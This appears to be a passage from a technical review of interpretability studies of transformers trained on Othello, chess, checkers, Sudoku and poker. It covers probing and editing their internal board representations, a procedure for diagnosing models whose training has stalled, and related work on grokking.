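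Linear probes assigned each square one of 13 labels, empty or one of six kinds of piece for each side. On 10,000 held-out games, the best probes labelled 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for untrained copies of the networks. A commenter on Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, pointed out that many boards can still contain errors when accuracy per square is this high. At 99.6%, up to 26% of boards could contain an error.

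Karvonen calls the labels "mine" and "yours", following the Othello result, but he fitted separate probes for White's turns and Black's turns. On White's turns, "mine" always means white, so the probes don't have to compute the exclusive-or that made the first Othello probes fail. Their accuracies therefore can't show whether the network codes pieces by colour or as mine and yours. A better test would apply a probe fitted on White's turns to Black's turns. Mine/yours coding may also save the network less computation in chess, since the two sides' pawns move in opposite directions.

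For his edits, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe direction from the activations. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against a board without the piece:

| Network | Legal on the edited board, no edit | Legal on the edited board, after edit | Legal on the original board, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
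| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

This test is easier than the Othello test because a network could do well just by no longer moving the deleted piece. But at least 6.6% of the larger network's moves after the edit (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only on the edited board, for example because a queen moved to the vacated square. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of its moves were. The edit therefore changed how the network treated other pieces too, though Karvonen found that it blurred the positions of nearby pawns.

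Edits to a single layer worked best in the middle of the 8-layer network, where 85.5% of moves were legal, and had almost no effect in the last layer. The representation of the board was most accurate after layer 6 in the smaller network and after layer 12 in the larger one. The larger network used its additional layers to continue computing the board.

Training on human games also led the networks to represent player skill, which random games don't reflect. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. After 20 random opening moves, the larger network won 16.7% of its games against a weak setting of the Stockfish engine. Adding a "high skill" direction to its activations raised this to 43.2%. The probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill, so the network was probably imitating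 weak players.

Karvonen's results show that a network can learn an editable representation of the board from human games if it has enough of them. Such networks can still be unreliable in unusual positions, as Balogh and Jelasity's adversarial games showed.

The way a chess network computes the board must depend partly on the notation. If the notation gives the start and end squares of each move, the last mention of a square nearly always shows whether it is occupied, but the network has to trace a piece back through earlier moves to identify it. Notation such as "Nf3" names the piece but usually not the square it left. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei proposes an algorithm for a GPT-2-style transformer that reads this second kind of notation.

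### A checkers board without legal moves

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) trained networks of one to eight layers on 22,607 human checkers games, and an 8-layer network on 16 million random ones. The 8-layer networks had 25 million parameters. Linear probes labelled the 32 playable squares as "mine", "yours" or empty. The best accuracy was 86.6% for human games and 87.2% for random ones, compared with 75.7% for an untrained network. The improvement is much smaller than in chess or Othello, and even the best probes mislabel about four squares per board.

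In 100 generated games, the 8-layer network trained on human play made 4,808 legal moves and no illegal ones, while the one trained on random play made only around 100 legal moves in total. The second network's board was at least as readable as the first's, so a readable board doesn't guarantee legal play.

The human-trained network's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks, because the network could have memorized its small data set. Training used 600,000 batches of 100 sequences, which is about 2,700 passes through the data if each sequence was one game. Karvonen checked whether generated chess games were new, but Joshi and colleagues do not report a similar check.

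Random play may be especially hard to predict in checkers because, under most official rules, a player who can capture must do so, and a single possible capture therefore makes every ordinary move illegal. The network also had to assemble moves such as "10-15" from separate characters. This may be why its one-layer version never produced a valid game, whereas a one-layer Othello network, with one token per square, made mostly legal moves. Joshi and colleagues made no edits, so it remains unknown whether either network uses the board that the probes found.

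### Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer with a 576-dimensional residual stream on 2.7 million puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell. The network reads the clues, then predicts the steps of a solving program, including the program's guesses and the points where it abandons them. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 test puzzles completely.

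Linear probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. So were probes for candidates, the digits that the rules still allow in an empty cell. Let $p_{S,d}$ be 1 if digit $d$ is present in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Then $d$ is a candidate in a cell with row $R$, column $C$ and box $B$ exactly when

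$$p_{R,d} + p_{C,d} + p_{B,d} = 0,$$

which a linear probe can check with a threshold. The same sums do not always reveal which digit is in a cell. Suppose that row 1 has a 7 in column 1 and a 3 in column 4, while row 2 has a 3 in column 1 and a 7 in column 4. If the 3s and 7s change places, every row, column and box still contains the same digits. The puzzle's remaining cells have exactly the same solutions, so a network gains nothing by distinguishing the two grids. In Othello, by contrast, the owner of a disc can matter many moves later.

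The 80% figure might have been higher with more data. Each cell probe had 5,184 weights but fewer than 5,120 training examples, because many cells were empty. Kniazev and Fijalkow also give no results for an untrained network to compare this with, although the digits in a row or a cell are weighted sums of the clues, just as the marks in tic-tac-toe are weighted sums of the moves.

The directions of the candidate probes provide better evidence. If the network builds them from equally strong, perpendicular directions for rows, columns and boxes, two cells that share one of these should have a cosine similarity of $1/3$. If it stores single cells and the probe adds up all 21 cells that could rule out a digit, the similarities should be different. For probes of the same digit after layer 6:

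| What the two cells share | Predicted from rows, columns and boxes | Predicted from single cells | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box and a row or column | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Only a row, a column or a box | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Only a line of three adjacent boxes | 0 | 0.29 | 0.05–0.06 |
| None of these | 0 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The measurements fit the first explanation much better. Some middle-layer attention heads also focus on particular rows, columns or boxes. They lower the scores of digits already there and raise the scores of missing digits. Replacing the output of any one of three such heads with its average raised the scores of illegal placements in that head's region by 0.9 to 1.7 and slightly lowered them in a comparison region.

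To test whether the network uses this record, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited it to show a digit as already present in the row, column and box of the cell the network was about to fill. At layer 4, the edit lowered the placement's score by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and changed the top prediction in over 99% of 300 cases. But the same edit lowered the score by 9 to 15 in the first three layers, before the record had taken its final form, so some of the effect may be general disruption.

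### A cell with one candidate left

In Sudoku, a naked single is an empty cell that can hold only one digit. For example, if a cell's row contains 1, 2 and 3, its column 4, 5 and 6, and its box 7 and 8, the cell must hold 9. Before the last MLP, the correct digit has the highest score of the nine for its cell in 98.8% of such cases. The network still has to choose this cell over the others.

Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the last MLP that make this choice. Each activates when one particular cell has exactly one candidate, and together they cover all 81 cells. An active neuron adds nearly the same amount $b$ to the scores of all nine digits in its cell. This multiplies their odds against placements elsewhere by about $e^b$ and barely changes the odds between the nine digits. The attention heads have already favoured the right digit, so raising the scores for the whole cell is enough.

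To test this, they used 1,000 grids with two naked singles and fixed the neurons for one of them at their average activation. The score for that single's correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 59 percentage points, while the other single's score rose slightly. The boost estimated from the neuron's weights alone is smaller, about 3, probably because it leaves out how strongly the neuron fires.

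This circuit reflects the solving program as well as the rules. The program always fills naked singles first, which the rules of Sudoku do not require. A network trained on random legal placements would still have to compute the candidates, but giving these cells higher probability would not improve its predictions.

An earlier forum post describes a network with the same dimensions, training set and accuracy, so it is probably about the same model rather than an independent replication. The post reports the same organisation by row, column and box. When its author suppressed the forced digit in one cell, the network mostly predicted other digits for that cell, which fits the division of labour between heads and neurons.

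### When part of the state is hidden

In Texas Hold'em poker, players combine their own hidden cards with shared ones, so the record available to one player doesn't determine the full state. The best a network can do is give a probability to each possible state $z$ after a history $h$, which researchers call a belief state. Its prediction for the next token $x$ is then

$$p(x \mid h) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, h)\,p(z \mid h).$$

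In Othello, $p(z \mid h)$ is 1 for the true board and 0 for all others.

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained an 87-million-parameter network on more than two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a two-layer probe did so about 98% of the time. They also hid the other players' cards and trained a two-layer probe to estimate the player's chance of winning. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated chances, accounting for about 35% of the variation in them.

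The probe results are weak evidence for a belief state. A player's visible cards determine the category of the hand and reveal much about the chance of winning, and the two-layer probe may have done part of the calculation itself. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, where the model has processed the cards least. Kamel and colleagues do not report an untrained baseline or any edits.

Their theory also predicts a different result. They prove that if a network stores its beliefs linearly, a linear probe can read the probability of any event that depends on the state. A player's hand category is such an event, yet the linear probe did much worse than the two-layer one. A more direct test would keep the visible cards fixed, change an opponent's bets, and check whether the network's estimate of the opponent's cards changes sensibly.

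### Separating the rules from everything else

Transformers trained on Othello, chess, checkers and Sudoku all encode information about the current state linearly, usually most clearly in the middle or later layers. Editing this information has provided evidence that the models use it in Othello, chess and Sudoku, but nobody has tried such edits in checkers. The form of the representation varies more between studies. Sudoku's rules favour representing rows, columns and boxes over cells, human chess games make player skill useful to represent, and notation changes how much a network must compute to work out the board. But the studies differ in game, notation and data at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one.

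Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, kept the board and architecture the same and changed the rules or the meaning of the tokens. They trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million random games of one variant, or on 40 million split equally between two:

| Game | Legal moves | Effect of a move |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | A disc must flank opposing discs | All flanked discs flip |
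| NoMidFlip | As in Classic | Only the two outermost discs in a flanked row flip |
| DelFlank | Any empty square next to one of the player's own discs | Flanked discs disappear |
| Iago | As in Classic, but with scrambled tokens | As in Classic |

DelFlank also has a different starting position. To compare games with different numbers of legal moves, Chawla and colleagues used the score

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)},$$

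where $P$ is the correct distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the network's, and $U$ gives every move the same probability. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much worse a prediction is than the correct one. A perfect network scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every network averaged at least 0.98 on each of its games.

### One board for two games

In the network that learned both Classic and NoMidFlip, probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. Chawla and colleagues edited one game's board with the other game's probe directions. These edits changed the predicted moves almost as effectively as edits with that game's own directions, even for DelFlank.

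The network therefore doesn't keep two completely separate boards, but successful edits don't prove that the boards are identical. If two directions have a similarity of 0.67, adding one still moves the activations two-thirds as far along the other. The researchers edited all eight layers with a strength they had not fully tuned, so this partial movement may have been enough for the edits to work.

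The network represents the Iago and Classic boards in the same arrangement but in different directions, probably because the same token refers to different squares in the two games. The similarity between the probe directions for the two games was only 0.03, no better than chance. It rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation of one set, compared with 0.68 for random directions after their own best rotation. A single rotation fitted across all layers also converted the network's activations for Classic games into ones that gave the right Iago moves, at every layer except the last.

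### Choosing between two sets of rules

A list of moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards. The best prediction then combines the two games' legal moves, weighted by how likely each game is. If $V_g(s)$ is the set of legal moves in game $g$ after a list $s$,

$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_g p(g \mid s)\,\frac{[\,x \in V_g(s)\,]}{|V_g(s)|},$$

where the bracket has the same meaning as in the tic-tac-toe sum. DelFlank allows so many moves that a random game soon includes one that is illegal in Classic. Chawla and colleagues calculate that, of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 would still be legal in Classic at move 5, and about 19 at move 10. A longer list that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from Classic.

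In such cases, the network seems to represent the game as Classic early on. At layer 5, probes recovered the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Adding a "DelFlank" direction at layer 2 or 3 shifted the predictions strongly towards DelFlank moves, and at layer 2 it also raised probe accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77%. The same edit at layer 5 had almost no effect.

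Classic and NoMidFlip both remain plausible for much longer, because their boards differ only after a move flanks at least three discs in a row. For this pair, the decisive edit was at layer 5. Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the two games to the MLP in layer 4, one attention head in layer 5, and the MLP in layer 5. The layer-4 MLP writes information about which game is being played, mainly on the squares where the two games imply different discs. The attention head then passes this information to later layers.

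The researchers tested the circuit on move lists legal in both games, measuring how the network divided its probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Without steering, the Classic-only moves received 48% of this probability. Steering the circuit towards Classic raised their share to 68%, and steering it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Steering another head in the same layer made no difference.

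Switching off the circuit raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. The total probability of valid moves fell more, from 99.9% to 96.4%, so the circuit probably does more than choose between the games. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and always mixed the games equally, so a network might develop a different mechanism if one game were rarer. A network that applied NoMidFlip's rule to Classic games would make no mistakes until a move flanked three discs in a row, so it could look competent despite having learned the wrong rule.

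## Checking whether a stalled model has learned the rules

A model whose training curve has gone flat may have learned everything it can from its games, or it may lack an accurate representation of the board, fail to use the one it has, or misapply one rule. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for distinguishing these cases in a game model. The four steps described here combine tests that researchers have used separately, mostly on models that trained successfully, and nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on a stalled one.

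### Step 1: compare the loss with its floor

Even a model that has learned the rules perfectly has a positive loss on random games, because it cannot predict which legal move comes next. The loss floor is the lowest average loss such a model can reach. For tic-tac-toe with uniformly random moves, a short calculation gives the exact floor.

Suppose that games stop at a win or a full board, that a "game over" token follows, and that a start token lets the model predict the first move too. After $k$ moves of an unfinished game, each of the $9-k$ empty cells is equally likely, so a perfect model loses $\ln(9-k)$ on the next move. (With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat.) It loses nothing on "game over", which it predicts with certainty. If $S_k$ is the chance that a random game is still going after $k$ moves, the floor per game is

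$$\sum_{k=0}^{8} S_k \ln(9-k).$$

Nobody can win before the fifth move, when X's three marks are equally likely to be on any of 84 sets of three cells. Eight of those sets are lines, so 8/84, or 9.5%, of games end on that move. The same method gives 8.8% for the sixth move, 26.4% for the seventh, 20.0% for the eighth and 35.2% for the ninth, which includes draws.

Now take a model that avoids used cells and has learned how often games end at each turn, but cannot recognise a win. If a share $h$ of the games that reach some turn end there, the model gives "game over" a probability of $h$ on every board. Its extra loss at that turn averages

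$$-h\ln h-(1-h)\ln(1-h).$$

The last two columns of the table give each turn's contribution to the average loss per game, in nats:

| Moves played | Games that get this far | Of these, games that end here | Perfect model | Extra loss without win detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% | 9.624 | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 9.5% | 1.254 | 0.314 |
| 6 | 90.5% | 9.7% | 0.897 | 0.289 |
| 7 | 81.7% | 32.4% | 0.383 | 0.514 |
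| 8 | 55.2% | 36.2% | 0 | 0.362 |
| 9 | 35.2% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12.158 | 1.479 |

The perfect model has a total loss of about 12.16 nats per game, and the model that cannot detect wins has a total loss of about 13.64. An average game has 8.63 predictions (7.63 moves and one "game over" token), so the losses per prediction are 1.41 and 1.58. If a run's loss levels off at 1.41, the model has finished learning. If it levels off at 1.58, the model has probably reached the kind of plateau that AlphaToe passed through before it learned to detect wins. The breakdown by turn can confirm this, since all the extra loss should come from predictions made after moves 5 to 8.

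Smaller gaps in a model's knowledge are harder to see. If a model recognised every line except one diagonal, and relied on the move count for that one, its loss would be about 12.54 nats per game, or 1.45 per prediction. A perfect model's loss is 1.41 per prediction, and someone who had not calculated that minimum could not tell from the training curve that the model still had something to learn. The perfect model's loss varies between games with a standard deviation of about 1 nat, so an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.03 nats, which is small enough to detect the difference.

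The lowest possible loss also depends on the set-up. If the same games had no "game over" token, a perfect model would still have a total loss of 12.16 nats per game, but spread over only 7.63 predictions, or 1.59 nats each. A loss of about 1.59 per prediction would therefore be the best possible without the token, but a sign that the model is missing a rule if the token is included.

For Othello, a program can estimate the floor by playing random games and averaging $\ln|L(h)|$, where $L(h)$ is the set of legal moves. The program has to choose moves in the same way as the one that produced the training data. The distance from the floor then limits how much probability the model can be giving to illegal moves. If a model gives them a total probability of $\varepsilon$ in some position, its expected loss there is above the floor by at least

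$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \ge \varepsilon.$$

A model whose average loss is 0.01 nats above the floor therefore assigns an average of at most 1% of its probability to illegal moves. But that 1% could come from complete failure in one position out of a hundred, so a loss close to the floor does not show that the model has learned every rule.

The rules alone don't determine the lowest possible loss on expert games, which also depends on how predictable the experts are. Averaging $\ln|L(h)|$ over their games gives the loss of a model that has learned the rules but nothing about strategy. A model with a lower loss has learned something about which moves experts prefer, but it could still predict illegal moves, so diagnosis has to start with its errors.

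### Step 2: sort the errors by rule

An overall error rate mixes mistakes with different causes. In Othello, a researcher can separate them by computing the legal moves for several deliberately wrong versions of the position and checking which version matches the model's predictions. After Black's c4 and White's c3, Black can legally play c2, d3, e6 or f5:

| Mistake | Illegal moves it would favour | Legal moves it would miss |
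|---|---|---|
| Used squares not excluded | c4 | none |
| Wrong player | b4, c5, d6, e3, f4 | c2, d3, e6, f5 |
| Missed flip of d4 | b2, f6 | d3 |
| Horizontal flanks ignored | none | f5 |

The test should use the model's probabilities as well as its top move. In this position, a model that ignored horizontal flanks would make no illegal predictions, and the only sign of the problem would be its low probability for f5.

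One position proves little, because random errors will sometimes match a pattern. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, 56 of which are illegal in this position. A model that spread its illegal probability evenly would put 9% of it on moves that are legal for White and 4% on b2 and f6. A pattern counts as evidence only if the model exceeds these shares over many positions. It also helps to separate positions before and after a forfeit, since a model that simply alternates between players will have the wrong player moving after a forfeit.

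In tic-tac-toe, the main comparison is between finished and unfinished boards with the same number of marks. A model that relies on the move count gives "game over" about the same probability on both. If a model detects some winning lines and misses others, the probability will differ from line to line. Tic-tac-toe has only 549,946 possible move lists, counting the empty one and all complete games, so a researcher can test every one.

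Othello has too many positions to test them all, and a sample of mostly common positions can miss a rare failure. If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent positions of one kind, its true error rate on that kind could be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). To check long diagonal flanks, for example, a researcher should collect thousands of positions in which a move is legal only because of such a flank.

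### Step 3: probe for each ingredient

If the errors suggest a missed flip, the board itself may be wrong, or the board may be right and the model may be using it badly. Probes help to separate the two. A researcher should train one for each ingredient that the suspected rule needs:

| Game | Ingredients to probe |
|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | which cells are full, who owns them, whether each line is complete, whether the game is over |
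| Othello | which squares are full, whose turn it is, which discs are "mine" or "yours", which discs have just flipped |

Every probe needs the controls already described for Othello-GPT, such as an untrained network and a baseline that ignores flips. Probing a stalled model also requires a reference model of the same design that has learned the game well. Without one, a probe error of 10% is hard to interpret, since the stalled model could represent the board poorly or the probe could be one that would do no better on any model. Both models should be tested on the same games, and each should have its own probe, because two networks can store the same board in different directions.

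With $e$ for the lowest probe error over all layers, a convenient summary is the share of the possible improvement that the stalled model has achieved:

$$\frac{e_{\text{untrained}} - e_{\text{stalled}}}{e_{\text{untrained}} - e_{\text{reference}}}.$$

A value near 0 means the ingredient is hardly more readable than in an untrained network, and a value near 1 means it is about as readable as in the reference.

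Researchers can also use the probes to test the errors more directly, by checking whether each illegal move the model predicts would be legal on the board decoded from its activations. If it would be, the model has probably applied the rules correctly to a wrong board. If not, the decoded board does not explain the mistake. Some moves will be legal on the decoded board by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as how often the same move is legal on an equally inaccurate board decoded from a different game with the same number of moves.

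### Step 4: edit the board, then repair it

The next test is whether the model's predictions follow edits to its board. It is best to run the same edits on the reference model first. In the synthetic Othello-GPT, edits reduced the average number of errors per case by about 96%, from 2.68 to 0.12. If a method works that well on the reference model but changes almost nothing in the stalled model, the stalled model probably does not use the board in the same way. If the method fails on both, the problem is probably the method or the choice of layers.

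Researchers usually replace a correct disc in a model's internal board with a wrong one. They seem not to have tried the reverse on a stalled model to check whether it has learned the rules. In positions where the model has a disc wrong and predicts an illegal move, a researcher could replace the wrong disc with the correct one. If the illegal moves mostly disappear, the later layers can apply the rules and the inaccurate board was the obstacle. If they remain, even though similar edits change the model's predictions elsewhere, the fault lies in how the model applies the rules. Because any disturbance might remove some illegal predictions, the researcher should also make edits of the same size to discs that do not matter, as a control.

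The four steps lead to different diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Errors | Probes | Edits | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board absent or inaccurate | Often legal on a wrong board | Much worse than the reference | Correcting discs removes errors, if the board is readable enough to edit | More training or data, more layers, or an extra loss for the board |
| Board present but unused | Follow simpler cues, such as the move count | About as good as the reference | Predictions ignore edits that work on the reference | More training, or training games in which the simpler cues fail |
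| Board used, one rule misapplied | Concentrated on one rule, even when the board is right | Good for the board, perhaps poor for what the rule computes from it | Predictions follow edits except where that rule matters | More examples in which that rule decides |
| All present, data at fault | Rare in ordinary games, common in unusual ones | Good on ordinary games, perhaps worse on unusual ones | Work in ordinary positions | A wider range of games |

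A real model may fit more than one row of the table. If the table suggests that something is missing, the most convincing test may be to train the model with it and see whether the stall ends.

### A stalled model that researchers repaired

The closest published parallel comes from arithmetic. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer transformers that multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that saw only the problems and their answers got less than 1% right. A second model, trained with written intermediate steps that the researchers gradually removed, reached 100%. This gave the researchers a stalled model and a working one with the same architecture to compare it with.

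The loss for each digit showed that the first model soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but never the four in between. The loss on those four stayed flat, even though they were by then the only source of loss and still produced gradients. A larger 12-layer model got stuck in the same way.

Bai and colleagues then probed for a quantity that each digit requires. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, with the lowest digits numbered 0, and let $r_{k-1}$ be the carry from the previous column. The running sum for digit $k$ is

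$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}.$$

The last digit of $\hat{c}_k$ is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. Linear probes recovered $\hat{c}_k$ much more accurately from the reference model than from the stalled model. The researchers also replaced single digits in the problem and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the stalled model, the middle answer digits did not respond properly to changes in some of the digits they depend on.

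Finally, Bai and colleagues trained a model without intermediate steps but with an extra loss that trained it to make the running sum readable by a linear probe. They report that this model reached perfect accuracy. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, although an extra loss might also help by making training easier more generally. They could have checked this by training another model to make some irrelevant quantity readable.

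The corresponding remedy for a game model is to train a board probe together with the network. Balogh and Jelasity did this in chess and found that it had little effect on how easily an adversary could force errors. Their models already made mostly legal moves in ordinary games, so the lack of a board representation may not have been the main problem. They also attached the probe to the last layer, so no later layer could use the board representation. A stalled Othello model would probably need the probe on a middle layer.

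### The championship Othello-GPT

The Othello-GPT trained on expert games is a real case of partial learning, and researchers have already carried out parts of the procedure on it. The figures come from Li and colleagues, who used black/white/empty labels for their probes:

| | Untrained | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | none | about 112,000 | 20 million |
| Top move illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
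| Lowest error, linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest error, two-layer probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Step 1 is inconclusive here because expert games have no known floor. On average, the two-layer probe gets about six squares per board wrong for the championship model, compared with one for the synthetic model. By the measure from step 3, the championship model has made about two thirds of the possible improvement. It has clearly learned something about flips, but its board is much less accurate than the synthetic model's.

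The championship model's error is lowest after the fourth layer and rises to 12.4% after the last, whereas the synthetic model's error falls until the seventh. The championship model's later layers may represent the board less accurately because they are computing which legal move an expert would prefer. That cannot fully explain the championship model's higher error, which is already 9.4% after the fourth layer, compared with 3.4% for the synthetic model.

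There is less evidence from edits. Li and colleagues' saliency maps suggest that the championship model uses its internal board, but they report error counts for edits only for the synthetic model. Nobody seems to have checked whether the championship model's illegal moves are legal on its own inaccurate board. "Board inaccurate" is therefore the most likely diagnosis, but this is unconfirmed.

Researchers disagree about why the championship model represents the board inaccurately. Li and colleagues describe the model as learning good moves rather than rules, which suggests that the style of play in its training games is the cause. Karvonen suspected that it had too few training games. Others have wondered whether the network is too small to learn both the rules and strategy, or whether it treats legal moves that experts avoid as illegal.

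Yuan and Søgaard provide the most useful comparison, because they trained the same designs on different numbers of games from both sets. The table gives the percentage of top moves that were illegal, for versions without earlier training on text:

| Training games | GPT-2, championship | GPT-2, synthetic | All seven designs, championship | All seven designs, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 20.9–49.8 | 35.6–73.6 |
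| 20,000 | 17.7 | 26.8 | 4.8–17.7 | 23.7–37.8 |
| about 120,000 (all championship games) | 5.6 | – | 3.6–5.7 | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6 | – | 13.6–21.2 |
| 2 million | – | 10.4 | – | 7.7–16.3 |
| about 20 million (all synthetic games) | – | below 0.1 | – | below 0.1 |

Every design made fewer illegal predictions when trained on 20,000 expert games than on 20,000 random ones. All seven designs also had a higher error rate after 2 million random games than after about 120,000 expert games. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if expert play prevented a network from learning legal moves. No network came close to an error rate of 0.01% with so few games of either kind, so the shortage of games is enough to explain an error rate of about 5%.

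The comparison has two weaknesses. Each model was tested on the kind of games it had trained on, and expert games probably resemble one another more than random games do, which would make them an easier test. Yuan and Søgaard also used default training settings, so the runs with more games probably included more training steps. The steep fall between 2 million and 20 million random games might be partly due to longer training.

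Results from chess suggest that the network was not too small. Karvonen's smaller chess model is about the size of Othello-GPT, and after training on enough human games it made legal moves almost every time, even though chess has more complicated rules. But Yuan and Søgaard found that larger models made fewer errors when trained on 20,000 games, so size may still matter when training games are scarce.

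The style of play matters more when a game becomes unusual, as the detours in Othello and the random openings in chess showed. More expert games would therefore probably reduce the 5% error rate on expert games, but might help much less in positions that experts never reach. An experiment could separate the effect of style from the effect of the number of games by training one network on 112,000 random games and another on 20 million games between strong Othello programs. Both networks and the two original models would then be tested on both kinds of game.

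One of Yuan and Søgaard's results does not fit this picture. When GPT-2 had to predict two moves in a row instead of one, its error rate rose from 5.6% to 28.1% after training on all the championship games, and from below 0.1% to 5.2% after training on all the synthetic ones. If errors on successive moves were independent, the two-move rates would have been about 11% and at most 0.2%. By contrast, the original championship model completed whole games without an illegal move when nothing disturbed it. Yuan and Søgaard take the high rates as a sign that predicting several moves is hard, but the gap for the models trained on synthetic games is so large that the details of the test are worth checking first.

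### Progress that the loss does not show

Sometimes a model with a flat loss only needs more training. The best-understood example is modular addition, in which a network computes the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all pairs of numbers below 113. It soon got every training example right but failed on the remaining pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

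The finished network treats numbers as angles. For five frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, it computes sines and cosines of $w_k(a+b)$, then scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up terms of the form

$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. After finding this mechanism, the researchers tracked it through earlier checkpoints with two measures. The restricted loss is calculated with only the five key frequencies kept in the network's output, so it measures how well the mechanism works alone. The excluded loss is calculated on the training examples with those frequencies removed. Removing them raises the loss only slightly while the network relies on memorized answers.

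| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | flat |

For about 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat while the network built the mechanism for solving the task. The test loss dropped only when the network discarded its memorized answers. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, seems to drive this change because the general mechanism needs smaller weights than the memorized answers do. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network did not grok.

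*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases in networks that learned other group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to one task, but these tasks are closely related.

A game model may plateau for a different reason. Othello-GPT's 20 million random games are too many to memorize easily, so there may be no memorized solution to discard. In modular addition, the gap between training and test loss also disappeared with enough data, although both losses still fell sharply after a delay. Grokking is more likely when a model is trained repeatedly on a small set of games, such as a sample of tic-tac-toe games or the championship set. In that case, training and test loss should be far apart, which is easy to check.

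Small data sets can also prevent a model from ever fully learning the rules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. This account correctly predicted semi-grokking, in which a network generalises late and only partly. A game model in that state would need more games, because it could train for much longer on the same ones without improving.

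According to the review, researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This is difficult with a stalled model, which has no finished mechanism. Games partly solve this problem because their rules specify in advance what a good mechanism should compute. To imitate the restricted loss, a researcher could decode the board at each checkpoint, apply the exact rules to it, and measure how well the resulting predictions match the true legal moves. To imitate the excluded loss, the researcher could remove the board directions from the activations and measure how much worse the model's own predictions become. During a plateau, improvement in the first measure would mean that the board representation is still developing, and growing damage in the second would mean that the model is coming to depend on it. Nobody seems to have tested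 these measures on a game model.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a measure that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It is based on how many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. Near a set of weights $w^*$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of $w^*$. For small $\epsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

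$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, is lower when the weights can change more without raising the loss. The researchers estimated it at many checkpoints by randomly varying the weights and measuring how much the loss rose. They then divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off.

In a small language model, most of these stages matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which word fragments tend to follow one another, then common short phrases. Later it formed an induction circuit, in which attention heads in two layers find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow again. The heads that would make up this circuit began to work together while the model was still learning phrases, before their attention patterns or the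 circuit's effect on the output measurably changed. In a tic-tac-toe model, the parts that detect wins might similarly begin to work together before their effect is measurable, since one part has to separate the players' marks before another can check the lines.

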